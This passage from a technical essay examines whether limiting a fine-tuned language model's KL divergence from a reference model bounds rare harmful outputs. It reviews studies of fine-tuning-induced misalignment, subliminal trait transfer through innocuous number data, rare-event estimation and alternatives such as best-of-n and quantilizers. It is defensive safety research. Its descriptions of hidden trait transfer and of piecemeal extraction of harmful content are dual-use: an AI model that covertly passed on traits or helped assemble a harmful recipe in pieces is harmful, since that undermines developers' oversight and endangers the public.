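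|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 35.7% | 30.0% | 41.6% | 90.7% |
| KL penalty, 0.1 | 1.6% | 19.2% | 0.0% | 44.6% | 87.7% |
| LDIFS | 18.8% | 36.0% | 29.4% | 39.5% | not tested |
| Persona vectors | 0.8% | 22.8% | 34.9% | 48.8% | 38.3% |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5% | 34.6% | 34.6% | 43.0% | 91.0% |
| Interleaving, random | 2.2% | 35.5% | 28.5% | 40.9% | 91.3% |
| Interleaving, selected | 1.0% | 36.3% | 36.1% | 40.3% | not tested |

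Kaczér and colleagues prefer interleaving with selected examples, partly because the model still learns the harmful behaviour in the training domain. They treat this as a proxy for learning whatever a customer wants to teach. That makes sense for a company that sells fine-tuning, but someone worried about one specific harm would rank the methods differently. The KL penalty was best at limiting harm in the training domain, though models trained with it still misbehaved on 19 per cent of questions there.

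The model trained with the KL penalty never learned the swapped arithmetic, which the original model almost always got wrong. Faroese was also unfamiliar to the original model, but the penalised model did slightly better on it than the unpenalised one.

In the mathematics experiment, accuracy fell as the coefficient rose, from 87.7 per cent at 0.1 to 78.3 per cent at 0.3 and 61.3 per cent at 1.0. The last figure is below the 66.3 per cent the model scored before training.

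Stopping fine-tuning earlier may avoid some of this trade-off. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) examined models at successive points in fine-tuning and found that they mastered the target task before they became broadly misaligned. This works only if someone can tell when to stop, which is again difficult when the harm is rare.

### Subliminal learning

A KL penalty can also suppress harmful behaviour that a model learns from data that looks harmless. In subliminal learning, a model with a hidden trait generates innocuous data, such as lists of numbers, and a second model trained on that data picks up the trait. In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) prompted Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to be malicious and had it write number sequences. They filtered out visible traces of the prompt and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on up to 10,000 sequences.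 The copy then gave misaligned answers to 29.6 per cent of open-ended questions.

| Training | Misaligned answers | Accuracy on number sequences | Change from ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 29.6% | 99.9% | – |
| KL penalty, 0.5 | 26.3% | 99.2% | −0.7 points |
| KL penalty, 1.0 | 20.1% | 96.4% | −3.5 points |
| KL penalty, 1.5 | 13.6% | 93.4% | −6.5 points |
| KL penalty, 2.0 | 9.9% | 91.1% | −8.8 points |
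| KL penalty, 5.0 | 3.6% | 87.6% | −12.3 points |
| Corridor | 6.5% | 99.9% | 0.0 points |

The last column measures accuracy on the number-sequence task, which the paper elsewhere labels training accuracy. A fall of 12.3 points means that the student reproduced its teacher's numbers less faithfully. It doesn't show whether the student also lost general ability, such as skill at mathematics or programming.

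The corridor in the last row is Liu and colleagues' own defence. Before training, they score a fixed set of answers that reveal the trait and combine the scores into one number. During training, they penalise the model only when that number leaves a narrow band around its starting value. This suppressed most of the misalignment with no measurable loss of performance on the main task.

They estimate that matching the corridor with a KL penalty means losing roughly 12 points. That is probably too high, because the corridor's 6.5 per cent lies between the results for coefficients of 2 and 5, and they tested nothing in between. Results also varied a lot between seeds, with a standard deviation of about five points for both the corridor and the KL penalty at 2.0.

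Targeting a specific trait is the corridor's advantage and also its main weakness, because a developer has to know the trait and write probe questions for it. A KL penalty at least resists changes nobody thought to list.

*On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) tries a compromise, a KL penalty that weakens during training, and studies how its timing and strength affect both the trait and task performance. Such a penalty may change what the model learns first, but it does little to limit how far the final model ends up from the original.

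### When the reference is already unsafe

Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, started from a badly behaved model, whereas the experiments above all started from well-behaved ones. The model, a small reasoning model called VibeThinker-3B, gave unsafe responses to 15.4 per cent of harmful requests. They trained it with GRPO to refuse such requests, with a KL penalty for moving away from the starting model. After training, the rate was 15.2 per cent, a difference well within the margin of error, and accuracy on 200 mathematics problems had fallen from 93 to 88 per cent.

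Every GRPO run included the KL penalty, so we can't tell from these runs whether the penalty preserved the model's unsafe behaviour. Removing that behaviour may also have required only a small divergence. If every request has a 15.4 per cent chance of getting an unsafe response, removing those responses and keeping the rest in the same proportions takes −ln(1 − 0.154), or 0.17 nats. The divergence would be much larger for requests that nearly always get an unsafe response.

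Anchoring the weights themselves did help. Latif and colleagues also trained the model with evolution strategies, which try random changes to the weights and move towards the ones that score well. Adding a term that pulled the weights back towards their starting values lowered the unsafe rate from 13.8 to 9.9 per cent, with mathematics accuracy at 92.5 per cent. Both versions used the same 30 training prompts, so this comparison is fairer than the one with GRPO, which used 1,000, but each result comes from one training run.

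### Does less divergence mean less forgetting?

A model can forget how to refuse harmful requests, so research on forgetting is relevant to safety. In an early experiment, Hawkins and colleagues adapted an image-captioning model to one human partner. Its accuracy on images from other games then fell by 2 per cent with a KL penalty and by 10 per cent without one. Both versions still learned to understand the partner.

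In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argued that divergence predicts forgetting regardless of the training method. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use, with supervised fine-tuning in some runs and reinforcement learning in others. Among models that performed equally well on the new task, those trained with reinforcement learning had forgotten less, even though their training included no KL penalty.

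The best predictor of forgetting was KL(reference‖policy), the reverse of the usual direction, measured on prompts from the new task. A curve fitted to it explained 71 per cent of the variation in forgetting among the language models. In a small image-classification experiment, where training could run to the end, it explained 96 per cent. The usual direction explained 93 per cent there, and total variation distance explained 80 per cent. Measures of how far the weights had moved explained 34 to 58 per cent.

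To test the explanation, Shenfeld and colleagues worked out which set of correct labels for the image task would require the least divergence from the original model. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so low divergence seems to matter more than the training method.

They also prove that, when answers are rewarded only as right or wrong and the model meets some conditions, reinforcement learning converges to the always-right policy closest to the original in KL(policy‖reference). If the model can represent it, that policy is the original with its wrong answers removed and the probabilities of its right answers all scaled up by the same factor. For example, if the original is right 10 per cent of the time, every right answer becomes ten times as likely, and the divergence is ln 10, or 2.3 nats.

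This result implies a much lower rate for rare harms than the ceiling does. If the original model produces a harmful output once in a million times and the reward wrongly marks it as right, its rate after training is one in 100,000, whereas the ceiling at 2.3 nats is 20 per cent. But, as with the optimum under a KL penalty, the lower figure holds only if training reaches exactly the policy the result describes.

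The link between divergence and forgetting looks weaker in other experiments. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of 0.52 across its models, methods and datasets, so a straight-line fit explains only about a quarter of the variation in forgetting. The paper estimated each divergence from only 100 examples, which may partly explain the weaker link.

Both papers measured forgetting as a drop in performance on other tasks. Shenfeld and colleagues used benchmarks of abilities such as general knowledge, instruction following and programming. A model could keep its scores on all of these benchmarks and still stop refusing a type of harmful request that appears once in a million prompts.

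### Aiming at the bad outputs

A KL penalty resists every change, so most of its effect is on behaviour unrelated to harm. Two papers target it more narrowly. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) adds a KL penalty on the tokens that matter most to safety, and tests it by fine-tuning on data that includes some harmful examples. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) measures how much less likely each safe answer becomes than under the reference model, then constrains large drops on individual prompts instead of the average drop.

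The most direct approach is to find the bad outputs and train against them. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025) is among the few papers that start from the problem of rare harm. Zhao and colleagues write that with billions of queries, even a one-in-a-million failure is a large risk. Ordinary reinforcement learning makes a bad output less likely mainly when it samples one, so as training succeeds and bad samples become rarer, it does less to reduce their probability further.

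The RePULSe method trains a second model to produce outputs that the reward model scores badly and that the main model might still write, then lowers the main model's probability of producing them. In a toy experiment, a small language model completed the prompt "This man is a" with at most two tokens, so the researchers could calculate the exact total probability of swear words and similar tokens. Ordinary reinforcement learning reduced that probability quickly at first and then hardly at all. RePULSe kept reducing it and reached a much lower level, with nearly the same average reward.

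The RePULSe experiments also included models with 135 million and 1 billion parameters, on a mixture of ordinary and adversarial prompts. Every method compared used the same KL penalty, so the results show the effect of adding direct suppression to an anchor. RePULSe gave a better trade-off between average performance and bad outputs than the other methods, even though it made half as many updates to the main model to compensate for its extra sampling. It also seemed to make the models harder to attack with optimised strings of text, but that test used only ten prompts.

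A KL penalty does little to stop training from suppressing rare outputs. Removing a one-in-a-million output while keeping the relative probabilities of all others the same adds only about a millionth of a nat to the KL divergence.

Harmful outputs are hard for RePULSe to find when they are rare. Zhao and colleagues warn that the second model may have little to learn from if the first model starts with few bad outputs, as it does with a one-in-a-million harm. RePULSe also relies on the reward model to identify bad outputs. If the reward model wrongly gives a nerve-agent recipe a high score, the second model won't be trained to look for it.

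### How small a rate could these tests detect?

None of these tests on full-length answers could detect a one-in-a-million harm. The next table shows the highest harm rate consistent with finding no harmful answers, at 95 per cent confidence and assuming the answers are independent.

| Study | Answers per trained model | Highest rate consistent with none harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 160 | 1.9% |
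| Latif and colleagues | 1,600 | 0.19% |
| Kaczér and colleagues, smaller model | about 2,400 | 0.12% |
| Zhao and colleagues, smaller model | 50,000 | 0.006% |

(The figure of 2,400 is inferred from the published rates, most of which are multiples of 1/2,400.)

The real uncertainty is larger, because many of the answers are to the same few questions. Kaczér and colleagues used eight general questions in three formats each, and Liu and colleagues also used eight. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* criticises the usual eight-question test for its low statistical power and replaces it with 240 prompts.

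Repeating a test can also change the result. Latif and colleagues evaluated the same models twice with the same recorded settings, taking the most likely token at each step. GRPO appeared to raise the unsafe rate by 3.0 points in one evaluation and to lower it by 5.5 points in the other. They based their main results on eight sampled responses per prompt instead.

The arithmetic of KL divergence gives no reason to expect that a penalty which cuts a common harm by 92 per cent would do the same for a rare one. In Kaczér and colleagues' experiment, fine-tuning raised the rate of misaligned answers from 0.08 to 18.8 per cent, which takes at least 0.86 nats on those questions. Raising a one-in-a-million harm a hundredfold can take as little as 0.00036 nats. At these minimums, a penalty on the whole answer with a coefficient of 0.1 would subtract 0.086 points of reward for the common harm and 0.000036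 for the rare one.

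## Can the divergence and the rare event be measured?

To calculate a ceiling on how often the policy produces a harmful output, a developer needs the policy's divergence from the reference model and how often the reference model produces such an output. The developer can estimate both by sampling, but a sample of 1,000 outputs will probably miss a change that affects one output in 10,000, and a guarantee about rare harms has to cover such changes.

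### Three ways to estimate the divergence

The plain estimator samples outputs from the policy and averages their log-ratios. It is right on average, but a small sample can give a very wrong answer. For example, the policy that reaches the ceiling for a one-in-a-million event at a divergence of 0.1 nats produces harmful outputs 1.2 per cent of the time. A sample of 50 outputs from this policy contains no harmful ones 55 per cent of the time, and the estimate is then −0.012 nats, although a true divergence can't be negative.

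A popular variant, which John Schulman proposed in 2020, adds π₀(y)/π(y) − 1 to each log-ratio. The extra term averages zero over the policy's outputs and makes each sample's contribution nonnegative. In the same unlucky sample, this estimator gives 0.00007 nats, which is still far too low.

Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, sample outputs from the policy, calculate the exact KL divergence at each position between the next-token distributions that the two models already compute, and add up the results. By the chain rule, the average of these sums is the sequence-level divergence. They prove that the variance of these sums is never higher than the plain estimator's. In the example, if the first token determines whether an answer is harmful, every sample gives exactly 0.1 nats, including samples with no harmful output.

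The estimators were tested on a GPT-2 model trained to write positive film reviews, using 512 prompts. The table shows the average and standard deviation of the estimates over repeated trials.

| Estimator | Average estimate | Deviation, 1 output per prompt | Deviation, 10 outputs per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain log-ratio | 6.76 nats | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Schulman's variant | 6.28 nats | 2.54 | 0.79 |
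| Schulman's variant, extra term reweighted | 6.76 nats | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Exact next-token divergence | 6.76 nats | 0.11 | 0.03 |

Schulman's variant did badly because π₀(y)/π(y) is enormous for an output that is likely under the reference but that training has made very unlikely under the policy, such as a negative review. Its low average comes from numerical errors in computing that ratio. The exact method has about half the variance of the plain one, so it needs about half as many outputs for the same precision. It also made training more consistent. When Amini and colleagues trained 18 models with each of these two methods, the exact one produced 76 per cent of the best trade-offs between reward and divergence.

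### Changes that all three miss

The exact method covers every possible next token, but only after text sampled from the policy. Suppose both models use a certain odd phrase in one output in 10,000. After that phrase, the reference gives a nerve-agent recipe one time in a million and the policy always gives it, but the two models are otherwise identical. The policy produces the recipe a million times as often as the reference, but the true divergence is 0.0014 nats.

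Ninety per cent of samples of 1,000 outputs don't contain the phrase. In those samples, the log-ratio of every output and the divergence at every position are zero, so all three methods give an estimate of exactly zero. Because the sampled values don't vary, the usual error bars have zero width and don't show that the estimate could be wrong.

The missed divergence can be much larger than 0.0014 nats. If the policy instead follows the phrase with one fixed text that has a log-probability of −10,000 under the reference, the true divergence is 1 nat, but the estimates are still zero.

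### What samples can prove about the divergence

McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, prove a limit on how large a KL divergence can be established from samples without assumptions about the distributions. Suppose we know the policy's probabilities completely but have only N samples from the reference, and we want a lower bound on KL(policy‖reference) that holds with 99 per cent confidence for every possible pair of models. Their theorem states that any method of computing such a bound gives a value no higher than ln N at least 96 per cent of the time. With a million samples, we can't expect to prove a divergence of more than 13.8 nats, even if the true figure is 1,000.

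The proof uses a second reference that samples from the policy with probability 1/N and from the first reference otherwise. No output is more than N times as likely under the policy as under this second reference, so the policy's divergence from it is at most ln N. But with probability at least 1/4, N samples from the second reference include none from the policy, which makes them indistinguishable from N samples from the first. A method that is reliable for the second reference must therefore give a low estimate for the first as well.

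This theorem is about lower bounds, but a safety guarantee needs an upper bound, and there the same kind of argument gives a worse result. A policy could match the reference except that, with probability 1/N, it writes something the reference would almost never write. At least a quarter of the time, N samples from this policy won't include such an output. Yet the divergence can be arbitrarily large, because the reference probability of that output can be arbitrarily small. So without further assumptions, samples from the policy can't establish any finite upper bound with 95 per cent confidence.

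An estimate can still be accurate without a guarantee. McAllester and Stratos tested several estimators of a related quantity, mutual information, with 128 samples per training step. When the true value was 106.3 nats, one lower-bound method gave 4.85 (ln 128). Their own method, which fits a model to the data and gives no guarantee, gave about 104.

### Finding no harmful outputs

The reference model's rate of harmful outputs is simpler to test. If the true rate is p, the probability of seeing no harmful output in n independent samples is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n. So if none of the n outputs is harmful, we can say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 3/n. If one is harmful, that limit rises to about 4.7/n.

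The rule assumes that the test prompts match those in use and that the judge detects every harmful output. If the judge misses half of them, the upper limit doubles to 6/n.

A tighter KL budget requires a more precise estimate of the reference rate. If a developer estimates the rate at one in a million when it is really one in 100,000, the true ceiling at 0.1 nats is 1.6 per cent, not the 1.2 per cent the developer calculated. At 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ nats, the same mistake makes the true ceiling about three times the calculated one, at three in 100,000 instead of one in 100,000. A rough estimate is therefore good enough for a loose budget, although a loose budget gives a poor guarantee.

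### Making rare outputs common

Importance sampling reduces the number of samples needed by drawing them from a different model, called the proposal, that produces the harmful output more often. Each harmful sample is weighted by its probability under the model being tested, divided by its probability under the proposal. Suppose the proposal gives harmful answers 10 per cent of the time, and each of them is 100,000 times less likely under the tested model. A thousand samples contain about 100 harmful answers, which give an estimated rate of one in a million for the tested model. Plain sampling would need millions of outputs to estimate the same rate.

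Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared this approach with activation extrapolation, which doesn't need to find any harmful examples. The model always chose its most likely next token, so a rare output could come only from a rare input. They estimated how often a random input would make the model choose a particular token. The true rates were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They measured these rates with 4.3 billion samples per case and gave each method about 65,000 samples to estimate them.

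The paper's main extrapolation method records the model's internal activations just before it chooses a token. It splits each activation into two uncorrelated parts and combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,000 real samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimated probability is the share of these that would produce the target token. The estimate is accurate only if the two parts are independent, and uncorrelated parts can still be dependent.

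The next table converts the errors that Wu and Hilton report into factors, so 5 means that an estimate was typically about five times too high or too low.

| Method | 1-layer model | 4-layer model |
|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 13 | 14 |
| Extrapolation from a fitted normal distribution | 11 | 12 |
| Extrapolation by recombining activations | 7.1 | 9.3 |
| Importance sampling, each input token treated separately | 4.4 | 7.5 |
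| Importance sampling, random walk through whole inputs | 6.1 | 5.3 |

These figures make every method look more accurate than it would be in practice, because Wu and Hilton first calibrated the estimates against known true rates, which a developer wouldn't have. They still thought extrapolation was promising. If a model computed a cryptographic hash of its input, importance sampling would fail because nobody could find an input that gives a chosen output. But treating the hash as random would give the right probability immediately.

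Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison without the calibration. Importance sampling often gave estimates of zero for the rarest tokens, and recombining activations tended to overestimate. Their method uses splitting, which breaks a rare event into stages. A one-in-a-million event might have six stages, with one in ten of the remaining samples passing each. Splitting was less biased than recombining, but its errors varied more from token to token. For a catastrophic harm, an estimate that is too high may be the better choice.

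### Methods for full answers

The reference rate in the ceiling formula is for a fixed prompt and random outputs, and two other papers from 2026 estimate this kind of rate. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) create a proposal distribution by steering the tested model, which means adding to its activations a vector that makes harmful answers more likely. To keep the proposal close to the original, they can mix the steered and original models' next-token probabilities or switch back to the original model after the first few tokens.

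Their method needed 10 to 20 times fewer outputs than plain sampling to produce matching estimates, and 500 samples were enough for probabilities of about one in 10,000. Such probabilities are common in models that seem safe. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 per cent of 313 harmful requests when it always chose the most likely token, but it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent of them when Angell and colleagues sampled 10,000 answers per request.

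The probability also depends heavily on the prompt's wording. For one question about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, Microsoft's Phi-4 had an estimated harm probability of 5 × 10⁻¹². For the worst of 25 harmless-looking rewordings, it was 0.0015. The lower figure is far too small for the researchers to check with 10,000 plain samples, but even if it is only roughly right, a rate measured on one prompt is a poor guide to the rate on similar prompts.

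Importance sampling fails when the steered model used as the proposal gives different kinds of harmful answers from the tested model. If the tested model gives its harmful answers mostly in code and the steered model gives them in plain English, the estimate can miss most of the risk and still look precise.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that does not need a separate proposal distribution. The method generates many answers in parallel from the tested model and periodically checks which look most likely to become harmful. Suppose there are 100 partial answers, each representing 1 per cent of the probability, and one looks dangerous. The program replaces it with ten copies, each representing 0.1 per cent, and drops some of the other answers, transferring their weight to those it keeps. If two of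 the ten copies become harmful, they add 0.2 per cent to the estimate.

Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is right on average even if the program evaluates the partial answers badly, though the estimate is then less precise. They can also reuse the same answers if the definition of harm changes. A proposal built for one definition may be useless for another.

### Extrapolating to the worst prompt

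*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates the highest probability of a harmful output among many untested prompts. It measures this probability for each test prompt, then extrapolates from the ten highest, assuming that −ln(probability) for the worst prompt follows a power law in the number of prompts. For example, if the worst of 100 prompts has a probability of 10⁻⁸ and the worst of 1,000 has 10⁻⁶, −ln(probability) has fallen by a quarter. Under the power law, it falls by another quarter with each further tenfold increase in prompts, so the forecast for the worst of 100,000 is about 0.0004.

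They tested this on Anthropic's Claude models, using 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72 per cent of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50, so some forecasts must have been much further off. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude.

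The forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time, and underestimates are the dangerous errors. Jones and colleagues also assume that future prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts, which would be false if an attacker adapted to the model.

### What a developer can certify

A developer with both models can compute the exact log-ratio of any output and the exact per-token divergence after any text. To get an upper bound on the total divergence from these values, the developer also needs a limit on how much an unseen output can contribute. The developer can set one by ensuring that the reference gives every token a probability of at least one in a billion, for instance by mixing in a small uniform distribution. The divergence at one token is then at most about 20.7 nats, so an output of 1,000 tokens contributes at most about 20,700 nats.

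If none of n sampled outputs shows any divergence, the 3/n rule implies that at most 3/n of all outputs do, so the divergence is at most about 62,000/n nats. Even in this best case, certifying a limit of 0.1 nats for a single prompt takes about 620,000 outputs. Keeping a harm that is one in a million under the reference model below one in 100,000 requires a limit of 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ nats, which takes about 4.4 billion outputs to certify.

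Testing the policy directly for that harm takes only 300,000 outputs, if none of them is harmful. The developer can use the same labelled outputs to calibrate a limit on harm, as conformal methods do. A measured divergence is more useful for harms without a reliable test, but then the reference model's rate of harm also has to be established without one.

Enforcing a KL budget is much easier than measuring whether a model meets it. A hard limit built into the policy, like the one Cohen and colleagues used, holds even for outputs that nobody has sampled. It also covers rare prompts, because it applies to each conversation separately, but it requires running both the policy and the reference model on every token after release.

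Enforcing the KL limit doesn't help measure the reference model's rate of harmful outputs. For that rate, advanced methods such as importance sampling can establish a lower bound more easily than an upper bound. An importance-sampling estimate is never negative and equals the true rate on average, so it can exceed 20 times the true rate at most 5 per cent of the time. An estimate of one in 10,000 therefore shows, with 95 per cent confidence, that the true rate is at least one in 200,000. It gives no upper bound, because the proposal distribution may have missed other harmful outputs. Parulekar and Liu likewise describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence, not certified bounds. Without further assumptions, the developer's best upper bound is still the 3/n that comes from finding no harmful outputs in n direct samples.

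### What an outside auditor can certify

An auditor who sees only outputs can't compute a log-ratio, and can't estimate probabilities by counting because long outputs almost never repeat. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) restates the theorem of McAllester and Stratos for this case, where the auditor has only n samples from each distribution. The highest lower bound the auditor can establish on the KL divergence is again ln n. The auditor can't establish an upper bound, and so can't confirm a developer's claim to have stayed within a KL limit, however many outputs they see.

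Sampled outputs can sometimes refute a claimed KL limit. Suppose the auditor finds 12 harmful answers in 1,000 from the policy and none in three million from the reference. The policy's rate is then at least 0.69 per cent and the reference's at most one in a million, each with 95 per cent confidence. The binary divergence formula then gives a KL divergence from the reference of at least 0.054 nats, so a claimed limit of 0.01 nats would be false.

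If the developer also discloses each output's log-probability under both models, the auditor can use the plain estimator and check importance weights. The exact next-token method requires the full distribution at every position, and steering requires the model's weights. With outputs alone, the auditor can still test the policy directly. If 300,000 answers are all harmless, the auditor can claim, as the developer could, that the rate of harmful answers is below one in 100,000. That result applies only to the harm and mix of prompts tested, and only until the next update.

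## Which limits do bound rare events?

A limit on the likelihood ratio of every output guarantees that no event becomes more likely by more than a fixed factor, which a KL limit can't guarantee. If no output can become more than 16 times as likely as it was under the reference model, an event with a reference rate of one in a million can't exceed 16 in a million. Developers can impose such a limit by drawing several outputs and keeping one, or by adjusting the model's probabilities as it writes. The drawback is that useful new behaviour can't become more than 16 times as likely either.

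### Capping the largest likelihood ratio

Max divergence, written D here, is the log of the largest likelihood ratio over all outputs. A limit of D means that π(y) is at most e^D · π₀(y) for every output y. Adding this up over the outputs in the harmful event E gives

q ≤ e^D · p

With D = 0.1, the probability of a one-in-a-million event can rise to at most 1.1 in a million, whereas a KL limit of 0.1 nats lets it rise to 1.2 per cent. A policy can reach the 1.1-in-a-million maximum by making every harmful output e^D times as likely and all other outputs slightly less likely.

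Under this kind of limit, the bound on the policy's rate of harmful outputs is proportional to the reference's rate. If the developer lowers the reference rate from one in a million to one in a trillion, the bound also falls by a factor of a million. Under a KL limit of 0.1 nats, the same change would lower the bound by a factor of only about two and a half.

The factor multiplies the reference model's rate of harmful answers on each prompt, so the limit is loosest on the prompts where that rate is highest. With Phi-4 as the reference and a factor of 16, the policy could give harmful answers up to 2.4 per cent of the time to the worst rewording that Angell and colleagues tested.

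### Between KL and max divergence

Rényi divergences form a family that runs from KL divergence to max divergence. For an order α greater than 1, the definition is

D_α(π‖π₀) = ln( Σ π(y)^α · π₀(y)^(1−α) ) / (α − 1)

The Rényi divergence of order α approaches the KL divergence as α approaches 1, and the max divergence as α grows without limit. At α = 2 it is the log of the average likelihood ratio over the policy's outputs, whereas KL divergence is the average of the log ratios. Under the policy that makes a one-in-a-million harmful event as likely as a KL limit of 0.1 nats allows, each harmful output has a likelihood ratio of about 11,900. It counts as 9.4, the log of that ratio, in the KL average and as the full 11,900 in the order-2 average, which brings the order-2 divergence to about 5 nats.

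To get a bound on q, sort the outputs into harmful and harmless, as in the derivation of the KL ceiling. This can't increase a Rényi divergence, so

q^α · p^(1−α) + (1 − q)^α · (1 − p)^(1−α) ≤ e^((α−1)D_α)

The second term on the left is never negative. Dropping it and solving for q gives

q ≤ (e^(D_α) · p)^((α−1)/α)

For p = 10⁻⁶, α = 2 and a limit of 0.1 nats, the bound is the square root of 1.105 × 10⁻⁶, or 0.11 per cent. Keeping the second term lowers the bound to 0.033 per cent, still 325 times the reference rate.

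The next table compares the limits for a one-in-a-million event. The last column gives the budget that keeps the event's probability below one in 100,000, calculated with the second term included.

| Limit on | 0.1 nats | 1 nat | 10 nats | Budget for at most 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 1.2% | 9.5% | 76% | 0.000014 nats |
| Rényi, order 2 | 0.11% | 0.16% | 15% | 0.000081 nats |
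| Rényi, order 10 | 4.4 in a million | 9.8 in a million | 3.2% | 1.0 nats |
| Max divergence | 1.1 in a million | 2.7 in a million | 2.2% | 2.3 nats |

Order 2 is a large improvement at 0.1 nats but hardly helps with the stricter target, where its budget is only about six times the KL budget. For this event and target, the budget doesn't reach 0.14 nats until the order is about 6.

### Best-of-n sampling

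Best-of-n sampling is the simplest way to cap likelihood ratios. It draws n outputs from the reference model and returns the one that a reward model scores highest. The returned output can be harmful only if at least one of the n outputs is harmful. If each output is harmful with probability p, the chance of this is at most n·p. With n = 16, a one-in-a-million harm has at most a 16-in-a-million chance of appearing in the returned output, even if the reward model gives harmful outputs the highest scores.

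The KL divergence of best-of-n is also easy to calculate. Give each output a rank u between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the reference's outputs that score lower. The reference's ranks are spread evenly, while the best of n has a likelihood ratio of n·u^(n−1) at rank u. The log-ratio is therefore ln n + (n − 1) ln u, and ln u averages −1/n over the best-of-n outputs. The divergence is

ln n − (n − 1)/n

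or less if some outputs have equal scores. For n = 16 it is 1.84 nats.

A developer who knew only the KL divergence of best-of-16 would have to allow for a harmful-output rate of up to 16.5 per cent, because another policy with the same divergence does reach that rate. This is about 10,000 times the true limit for best-of-16. For best-of-1,000, the divergence is 5.9 nats and the KL ceiling is 48 per cent, while the true limit is 0.1 per cent.

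The tighter guarantee need not reduce answer quality much. If quality follows a normal distribution and the reward model measures it correctly, best-of-16 raises the average by 1.77 standard deviations. No policy within 1.84 nats of the reference model can raise it by more than 1.92 standard deviations, according to the formula of Aouad and colleagues.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor's 2016 paper on quantilizers proposed a similar method for limiting harms without having to describe them in advance. A quantilizer picks at random from the highest-scoring fraction of a base distribution, for instance the top sixteenth. Every output in that group becomes 16 times as likely, and every other output becomes impossible. The expected amount of any harm is therefore at most 16 times what it was under the base distribution. This limit is useful as long as the base distribution seldom causes the harm.

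The quantilizer has the highest average score of any policy with a likelihood ratio of at most 16. It starts with the highest-scoring outputs and multiplies their probabilities by 16, the most the limit allows, until the probabilities add up to 1. In the example with normally distributed quality, it gains 1.97 standard deviations, compared with 1.77 for best-of-16.

Both methods are harder to apply to agents. A program can draw 16 answers and discard 15, but it can't run 16 agent sessions on a customer's database and keep the best one, because discarding a session doesn't restore the data it deleted. It would have to run the sessions in a simulation first. Choosing the best of 16 actions at every turn is possible, but the likelihood ratio limit of 16 then applies to each turn, so the guaranteed limit for a 50-turn session is 16⁵⁰, or about 10⁶⁰.

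### Near access-freeness

Vyas and colleagues use the comparison with a safe model, described earlier, to define a form of copyright protection called near access-freeness. A model is k-near access-free if, for every copyrighted work and every prompt, its divergence from the safe model for that work is at most k. If the limit is on max divergence, any event is at most 2^k times as likely as it is under the safe model.

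The base is 2 because Vyas and colleagues measure divergence in bits. A limit of 10 bits, or about 6.9 nats, allows a factor of 1,024. Misreading the limit as 10 nats would give a factor of 22,026.

With a KL limit of k bits, and a log-ratio that stays within a fraction w of its average except with probability δ, the bound is

q ≤ 2^((1+w)k) · p + δ

Such bounds suit copyright unusually well because a safe model is so unlikely to reproduce a long text by chance. If the safe model gives a 100-token passage a probability of 2⁻⁴⁰⁰, a max-divergence limit of 50 bits keeps the probability at or below 2⁻³⁵⁰. But for a harm with a reference rate of one in a million, or about 2⁻²⁰, a limit of 20 bits guarantees nothing. In the KL version, the first term is negligible for the long passage unless k is very large, so the bound is roughly δ.

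Vyas and colleagues also show how to build such a model. They split the training data so that each copyrighted work is in only one half, and train a model on each half. To limit max divergence, the combined model takes the lower of the two models' probabilities for each output, then rescales the results to add up to 1. For any work, the model that was not trained on it serves as the safe model. The rescaling divides by 1 minus the total variation distance between the two models on that prompt. If the distance is 0.5, the combined model makes any output at most twice as likely as the safe model does, which is a limit of one bit.

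### How a near access-free model can still copy

*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Aloni Cohen, 2026) proves that near access-free models can reproduce training data word for word. (This is not the Cohen whose work on imitation is described earlier.) One weakness is that the limit k can differ between prompts. For some training algorithms, the two-model construction repeats a copyrighted text when the prompt contains only the text's ideas, which copyright doesn't protect, as long as those ideas identify only that text.

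The rescaling step can cause this. Suppose a prompt summarises a short story. The model that saw the story recites it with certainty, and the other model spreads its probability so evenly over possible texts that it gives the story only 2⁻³⁰⁰. The story is the only text that both models give any probability, so after rescaling, the combined model recites it every time. The bound still holds, but k is 300 bits on this prompt.

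The limit's other weakness is that it covers only one output at a time. Cohen describes a user who sends a fixed series of prompts and recovers k bits of the training data with each. At 10 bits per prompt, a passage with 1,000 bits of information takes 100 prompts to recover. Similarly, a limit on each answer doesn't stop someone from collecting a nerve-agent recipe in pieces. To bound that risk, the harmful event and the limit must both cover the whole series of answers.

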